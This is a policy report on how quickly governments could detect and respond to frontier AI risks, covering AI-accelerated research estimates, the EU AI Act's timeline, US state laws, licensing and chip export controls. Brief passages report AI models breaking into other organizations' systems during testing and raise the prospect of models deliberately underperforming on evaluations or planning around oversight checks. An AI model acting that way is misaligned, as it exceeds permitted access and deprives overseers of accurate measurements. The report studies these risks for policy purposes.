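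The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026) warned in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Cotra's model also depends heavily on how much computing power limits research, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra and Mowshowitz both say that a naive extrapolation leads to extremely powerful, self-improving AI within about a year, but that would require the acceleration to keep compounding, which one year of data can't establish.

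Still, if the reasoning is even roughly right, researchers' work must speed up several-fold before overall progress doubles. Monitoring how developers use AI in their own research could then give earlier warning than waiting for test scores to improve.

### Who knew, and when

The faster pace began around October 2025, and the first independent estimate appeared about 13 months later, on November 5, 2026. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a change in trend takes time to distinguish from noise. The rest depended on what Anthropic noticed and chose to publish.

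Its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, as METR pointed out in its review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In particular, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly working more than twice as fast, although some of his colleagues disagreed. If half of a researcher's job is something other than coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, then even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold increase would therefore suggest that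 the other half had sped up too. But when coding takes less effort, people also write code they would not have bothered with before. An outsider could therefore have suspected a large speed-up in the summer but could not have measured it.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

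The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, which call for very different plans. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

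| Date in 2026 | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| June | Engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–25 |
| August | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| Late September | Acceleration is at least 1.5 times |
| November 5 | METR estimates about 2 times |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold |

Unless Anthropic briefed them privately, officials learned how close it was to a doubling nearly four months after July 15, the date the August report applied to. The other nine months or so of the delay came earlier, when even the company may not have recognized what was happening.

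Officials would not have learned the answer sooner from public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at those models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The best-known public measurements were also saturating.

Statements from insiders, the closest thing here to the anecdotes that gave early warning in other fields, came before measurement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down on September 12, eight weeks before METR published its estimate. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves, and an official had good reason to discount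 such statements from a company preparing to sell its shares. METR had less to gain, and the number it published was much higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that two years' worth of progress at the old rate happens in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy applies when the company observes or expects such a doubling.

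On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

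Because the threshold counts expected progress, it works partly as a warning. Anthropic had a practical reason to include expected progress. In its October filing for the share sale, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Test scores measure the result of finished research, so a company that waits for them will tend to act late.

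However, expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations. In its filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason because publishing the details might worsen the problem METR was measuring. The redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

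### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

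By late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI's contribution may have grown quickly between the two statements, but more likely they reflect different standards. AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before if it makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. We can't tell from an interview which explanation is right, but someone with access to the index could at least check whether its trend had changed.

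The October report is also a reason not to generalize from Anthropic. Progress at the two companies may really differ, or they may measure it differently. A government that wanted to know how fast frontier AI was advancing overall would need comparable figures from each developer.

### What disclosure could change

In biology, a government can do most of the measuring itself. It can test any model on sale and pay for a laboratory trial, but its main difficulty is knowing what the results mean for a real attack. For AI-accelerated research, the companies hold the most informative results. Biological knowledge tests probably give warning too early, whereas test scores tend to show an acceleration in research only after it has begun. Such an acceleration would also shorten the lead time for biology. If it doubled the pace of progress on biological abilities, a threshold that had been two years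 away would be one year away.

Disclosure rules could help governments learn sooner what developers know. If Anthropic had been required to give officials the private version of its August report when it published the public one, they would have seen the estimate of nearly two. METR's assessment came out between two and three months later, a lead slightly shorter than the task time horizon's recent doubling time. Several governments have begun to introduce disclosure duties. These would be more useful here if they covered the estimate and its range, because a developer required to report only whether a threshold had been crossed would have answered "no" in August.

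Securities law may already have achieved some of this by accident. Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. But such filings are meant to inform investors about risks to their money, and a company with no plans to sell shares to the public would not have had to file anything.

Confidential reporting would answer Anthropic's objection to publication, because officials could read the evidence without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the material, which would work once but not provide a series of measurements. A standing duty to report would be better, although companies might respond by writing down fewer frank estimates.

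No reporting rule can help during the months before the developer itself notices the change. To catch the change in that period, a government would need its own evaluators working with the developer's internal data as it accumulates. METR's assessment took a little over half a person-year of work, so finding enough staff is a smaller obstacle than getting them access.

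## Licensing and legislation: how long they take

Evaluators with access to a developer's data can tell officials that a capability is close, but officials also need the legal power to respond. The strongest power under discussion is licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing their most advanced models. Neither the European Union nor the United States has such a law for frontier models, so estimates of its response time must rely on similar laws.

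### What a license would require

A licensing law has to specify which developers or models need permission, what standard they must meet, who checks that they meet it, and who can refuse permission, since without the power to refuse, the law only creates a duty to report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that regulators tend to use computing power, revenue or spending to decide which companies a law covers, because companies have to know in advance whether it applies to them. These are imperfect proxies for danger, which would be the ideal criterion, but they are easier to administer and more predictable.

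The usual proposal for the standard is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require developers to make one before development starts. It uses the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models, and argues that such a scheme would be constitutional. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Governments could encourage developers to take part by making it a condition of access to the newest chips.

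Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) supports starting with contracts between AI companies and an independent supervisor, because these can begin while legislators write the law. But contracts bind only companies willing to sign, so the paper concludes that durable oversight needs licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. It also sets out rules for the power to stop a system, including what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal quickly. The supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act, since a regulator can also fail by never using its powers.

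Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing in 2023. They expected capable models to keep getting cheaper to build, so that licensing could only briefly keep them from people who would misuse them, and they thought it would concentrate power in a few companies. AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking supports the first point. A license that foreign open-weight developers could ignore might delay a dangerous ability by only a few months. Those months would still help if defenders used them, but they would be a small benefit from a law that took years to pass.

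### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The response time for a new law includes drafting, adoption, technical standards, staffing and first enforcement. The EU's AI Act has now been through all of these stages, at least in part. The Act lets developers release a model without permission, so it is not a licensing law, but it does have a trigger, a standard, an examiner and a power to withdraw models from the market.

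| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | October 2020 | April 21, 2021 | 6 months |
| Adoption | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | 39 months |
| Technical standards (first one) | May 2023 | July 12, 2026 | 38 months |
| Setting up the AI Office | January 24, 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 18 months |
| Wait between entry into force and enforcement powers | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2026 | 24 months |
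| First formal information requests | August 2, 2026 | August 24, 2026 | 3 weeks |

Five years and three months passed between the proposal and the start of enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Some stages overlapped, so their lengths do not add up to this total.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives most of the political dates. In October 2020, the leaders of the member states asked the European Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act the following April, and the Council agreed on its position on December 6, 2022. Parliament adopted its amendments on June 14, 2023, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on December 9. The Act entered into force almost eight months later, after both institutions had held final votes and the EU had published the text.

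The Commission's draft contained no rules aimed at general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out six days before the Council agreed on its position, and Parliament then wrote detailed duties for developers of such models into its amendments. Because a bill was already under way, those duties became law less than 14 months after Parliament's vote, but the Commission could not enforce them until about three years after it.

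The technical standards, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, took longer than planned. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. The work required consensus among representatives from more than 20 countries, many of whom were new to writing standards. In October 2025 the two standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional measures. They gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well.

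According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC adopted the quality-management standard on July 12, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after adoption, the Commission must review each standard, and companies can rely on it as proof of compliance only once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal.

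Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year, from autumn 2024 to July 2025, so these models did not have to wait for the standards. The code is voluntary, and Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed it. Developers that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they obey the law. A code seems the better choice for technology that changes quickly, since a standard that takes three years to write may describe systems no longer in use.

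### The amendments of 2026

The late standards led the EU to postpone part of the Act. Companies would have had to prove compliance by August 2, 2026 without final benchmarks, so on November 19, 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved them on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

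According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. They did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026, just over a year after the proposal.

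The EU needed eight months to amend a law that had taken 39 months to adopt. Governments can revise a law much faster than they can write one, but this also means they can weaken or delay it shortly before it applies.

### Staffing and the first investigations

The Commission created its AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, and the office formally became operational on August 2, 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). Soares reports that by July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Member states have been slower. They had to name a contact point for enforcement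 by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the European Parliament's think tank, cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Christoph describes three powers that the office is meant to use in order. It can first demand documents. It can then evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. Finally, it can require changes or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also close a case early by making a developer's promises legally binding.

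The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could recall models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first such statement about specific incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

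In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. That would be about five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and the Commission would have used only the first of its three powers.

The investigations could also fail because the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's standing powers do not apply to a model until it is close to release, and would not cover the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

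A contested case could take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within four months of the main duties taking effect. Christoph points out that the Commission issued no fines in the first year, and it did not fine X until December 2025.

### California, New York and the duty to report incidents

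American states have moved faster with narrower laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which amounts to licensing.

California's legislators introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, a year after its introduction. One year understates the time, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill introduced in February 2024, 23 months before the law took effect. Officials are still deciding how to implement the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will take 22 months. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

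Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines help only once the developer knows about the incident, and Anthropic did not notice its January 2026 break-in until August.

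How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its deadlines. California counts a loss of control as one only if it causes death or injury, so a model that broke into a company and copied its data might not qualify under that heading. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

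A less noticed provision of the California law is probably more useful for early warning. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. The state can keep these summaries confidential. This is close to the standing duty that would have helped officials follow Anthropic's acceleration, although a summary may leave out the estimate an official most needs.

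### Bills that have not become law

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it has not published a bill. Britain has one of the most capable testing institutes in the world, so a shortage of measurements does not explain the delay. Time spent before drafting begins adds to the total time needed to decide, even if Parliament then acts quickly.

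The US Congress has had the opposite problem, with many competing texts. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, and Restrepo thinks it could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Of the three, the Senate draft would come closest to licensing, because it includes the power to block a model.

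On September 24 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any bill it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

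Federal legislation could also shorten or lengthen response time, depending on which parts take effect first. If Congress overrode the state laws immediately but gave a new federal board two years to write its rules, governments would have less power to act during those two years than they have now.

### How long medicines licensing took

Medicines licensing in the United States shows how the time to set up a system differs from the time per decision. A senator introduced a bill to strengthen drug law in June 1933, but it stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the law the next summer, which required companies for the first time to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Setting up the system took five years from the first bill, but only about nine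 months from the disaster, because a draft was ready.

The first version of the license was weak because a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress first required active approval and proof that drugs worked.

Today the FDA takes up to two months to decide whether to accept an application for a new drug. It then aims to rule on an ordinary application within ten months, or six for a priority drug. It can act much faster in an emergency. Pfizer applied for emergency authorization of its COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020 and received it three weeks later, on December 11. The FDA could act this quickly because Congress had created the emergency power in 2004 and the agency had published its criteria before the application arrived.

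Licensing AI models at the ordinary speed would hold back the whole industry. At the recent doubling time of about 110 days, AI's time horizon on software tasks would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review. An examiner would have to decide within weeks, which is long enough for routine tests but not for a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. The alternative is to license the developer, inspect it continuously and examine individual models only when they approach a capability threshold.

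### What standing powers save

A standing power is one that a government already holds when the warning comes. Without it, response time runs through every stage:

drafting + adoption + standards + staffing + enforcement.

With a law already in force and an examiner already at work, it shrinks to

adjusting the trigger (if necessary) + enforcement.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will, according to Pinsent Masons. The Act's recitals assume that developers know this before training finishes because they have to reserve the computing power. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European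 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. Designating a single model should therefore be faster than changing the threshold.

The time is saved only if the examining agency already has trained evaluators when the warning comes. If it doesn't, the total also includes the time needed to hire and train them. The AI Office took 18 months from its creation to become operational and is still understaffed.

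### If-then commitments and the objections to them

Standing powers shorten response time. If-then commitments shorten the time to decide, because they tie measures chosen beforehand to a test result. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives an example from companies' safety policies. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company would need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal the model. A company that wasn't ready to provide this assurance would halt further development until it was.

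Painter, METR's policy director, argues that this lets people who disagree about the pace of AI progress accept the same plan. Anyone who thinks dangerous abilities are far away should not object, because in that case the measures never apply. The argument is mostly right, but preparing for the measures can still take substantial resources. Painter mentions a startup of about 30 people that might have to stop its research and assign everyone to security.

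One objection is that triggers become outdated. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed computing threshold covers models that are less dangerous, or misses dangerous ones that need less computing power. Painter describes the same problem with tests. On RE-Bench's day-long research problems, models already did about as well as people do in their first two hours. To address this problem, the EU must update its threshold and can designate individual models. Painter suggests adding triggers that don't depend on tests, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research. These are harder to saturate, but waiting for incident reports in particular would lose much of the lead time that testing provides.

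Tests can also be gamed. Developers choose how hard to look for an ability and can present a brief search as if it showed the most a model can do. Painter therefore wants outside experts to check whether a company made its tests progressively harder until the model failed. The AI Office's power to appoint its own evaluators goes further, since the company would not control the testing. Neither measure addresses a model that deliberately underperforms. *Who Can Say No?* similarly argues that people designed every existing form of oversight for slower technologies, not for a system that can read the check and plan around it.

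Another worry is that early rules will fit the wrong technology, and the AI Act gives this some support. Its first draft was written without general-purpose models in mind, and its research exemption may exclude the models that caused the first serious incidents. The usual reply is to put the powers and duties in the law and leave the technical details to codes and delegated acts, which officials can change in months. That would have helped with the tests and thresholds, but it can't fix an exemption in the law itself. A standing power written now should cover models in internal use.

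Painter notes that some companies' policies contain an escape clause for cases where rival developers already have a dangerous ability. A company may then judge that being the only one to stop would increase the risk, and continue after notifying the authorities. Under a voluntary policy, the company makes that judgment itself. A law could leave it to a regulator, but only for companies the law covers.

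### Estimates of response time

| Measure | Evidence | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| New law on disclosure and incident reports | California, New York | 1 to 2 years |
| New law with a power to refuse or withdraw models | EU AI Act, US medicines law | 3 to 6 years |
| Standing power, urgent case with criteria ready | COVID-19 vaccine authorization | about 1 month |
| Standing power, ordinary case | FDA reviews, EU inquiries of 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
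| Standing power, company contests the case | EU case against X | about 2 years |

The lower figure of three years for a new law comes from the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added to a bill already in progress. A disaster could speed up adoption, as one did in 1938, but a government could not count on having a finished draft, a standard and trained examiners ready when it happened.

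In most cases, government action would probably take three to six years without standing powers and one to twelve months with them. The second range is less certain because no government has yet forced a frontier model off the market under a law like the AI Act. If officials first had to change the threshold by delegated act, the process would take another three to six months for possible objections, plus the time to write the act.

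## Compute controls: how long they take to have an effect

Besides licensing developers, governments can restrict the computing power developers need. Export controls limit who may buy advanced chips. Legal thresholds impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. Mechanisms built into chips or data centers could check where the hardware is and how it is used, or limit its use. An export control can take legal effect within days, but it may take years to change what buyers can build, because they keep the chips they already own.

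### US chip controls since October 2022

An export control works in stages. Officials write a rule, the rule takes legal force, sellers stop delivering, and the restricted buyers gradually fall behind everyone else. Response time has to include the last stage, because the control doesn't affect AI abilities before then.

The legal stage is quick. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its latest chip rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect three days later, before public comments. Data centers that already serve the affected customers have 90 days to get a license, and some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period.

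The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), which covers the years up to September 2025.

| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia announces the H20 and two other chips a month later |
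| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Huawei keeps building chips from stockpiled memory |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The new administration drops it in May |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | BIS allows sales again in July |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Nvidia stops the sales in November 2026 |
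| November 2026 | Restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Existing providers have until February 2027 to get a license |

The first rule had a large loophole. It restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with each other, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS relied too much on this speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS took 12 months to close the loophole and another 18 months to restrict the H20, Nvidia's next design for China.

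Policy reversals have also caused delays. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Chinese access to chips in other countries, but the government abandoned it before its main obligations took effect. The H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China, went on sale there with a 25 percent tariff paid to the US government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia then ended the sales itself, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) still treats both a negotiated loosening and strict enforcement as possible. A policy that takes years to work can therefore be changed several times before it has an effect.

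Export law can take effect much faster on a model that its developer hosts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required a license before Anthropic could make its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Nobody can remotely disable a chip that a foreign buyer already has unless its maker built in a way to do so.

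### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Buyers often see a restriction coming. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's slow process can reveal its plans, and that BIS sometimes permits sales for a period after a rule takes effect. Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 also require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

Stockpiles can delay the effect of compute controls. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making about 430,000 of its 1.5 million AI chips for 2026 with Samsung memory it had stored by the end of 2024 and memory smuggled in during 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would mean the restriction took about two years to have its full effect on Huawei's production.

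Smuggling weakens the controls for longer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate combines two approaches:

- **Diversion:** Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. This gives a median of 530,000.
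- **Resale:** Reporters have counted sellers on the Chinese gray market and asked how much they sell. Multiplying the two, and adding chips that never pass through dealers, gives 700,000.

The detection rate is a guess, and Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 percent. Customs records support the view that the smuggling trade is large. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

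Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. Until November 2026, they could generally rent them abroad, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance". The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but BIS acted first, requiring a license to supply chips to any data center that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 750 H100s). The limit applies across linked data centers and covers chips that an operator bought earlier for another purpose. But the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a front company may be hard to recognize.

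BIS closed this gap 49 months after the first chip controls. The market reacted almost at once. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business had been delayed or canceled by early December.

Domestic chips are a slower way around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate of eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a Huawei chip, compared with about three months for similar chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

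### How a gap in computing power grows

Suppose a control freezes a restricted buyer's stock of AI chips while everyone else's stock, initially the same size, doubles each year. After t years, everyone else's stock is 2ᵗ times as large as the buyer's. It is twice as large after one year and takes about 3.3 years (log₂ 10) to become ten times as large. Even a perfectly enforced control would therefore look weak for the first year or two.

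Actual computing stocks have grown faster than this. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a buyer whose stock was frozen would face a tenfold gap in under two years. Growth has since slowed. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

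China's stock is also growing. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of it, the total at the end of 2025 was about two million, and Huawei's production alone would add 44 percent in 2026. The last column of the table assumes that this rate continues while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Time | World doubles yearly, buyer frozen | World grows 3.3-fold, buyer frozen | World grows 2.5-fold, buyer grows 1.44-fold |
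|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 4 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 8 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Gap reaches 10 | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |

Other Chinese chipmakers, continued smuggling and legal imports would make the gap grow more slowly than in the last column. The calculation also leaves out the initial gap, which was already large, and chip failures. More importantly, a developer that can wait can train a larger model without more chips. The same chips can do ten times as much computation by running ten times as long. National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips one company can devote to one model.

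If "effect" means halving a restricted country's computing power relative to the rest of the world, the last column gives about 15 months. Stockpiles also take time to run out, and officials need time to find the loopholes in their first rule, so a fair estimate of the response time for export controls is one to three years. An effect on dangerous capabilities could take longer, because less computing power does not necessarily mean weaker models.

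### Why a fixed training threshold loses meaning

A training threshold applies only to models trained after it takes force, and models below it become more capable as developers learn to do more with the same computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but BIS formally removed that control in November 2026, so it never had an effect.

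EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every eight months, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 14. If a given ability takes C₀ operations today, then t months from now it will take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

The EU's legislators agreed on their threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, and the Commission could enforce the related duties from August 2026. Training efficiency would double four times in those 32 months, so matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations at the start would take only about 6 × 10²³ by the end, one sixteenth as many and well below the threshold. Across the interval for the doubling time, the reduction ranges from 5-fold to 84-fold.

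Developers have also been using four to five times as much computation each year, so the threshold catches more and more models. More than 30 had reached about 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but miss more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. To keep pace with efficiency gains alone, the EU would have to halve the threshold every eight months, and the objection period for a single change lasts three to six months. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation people use to run a model, although AISI found that recent models hack better when they can use more of it.

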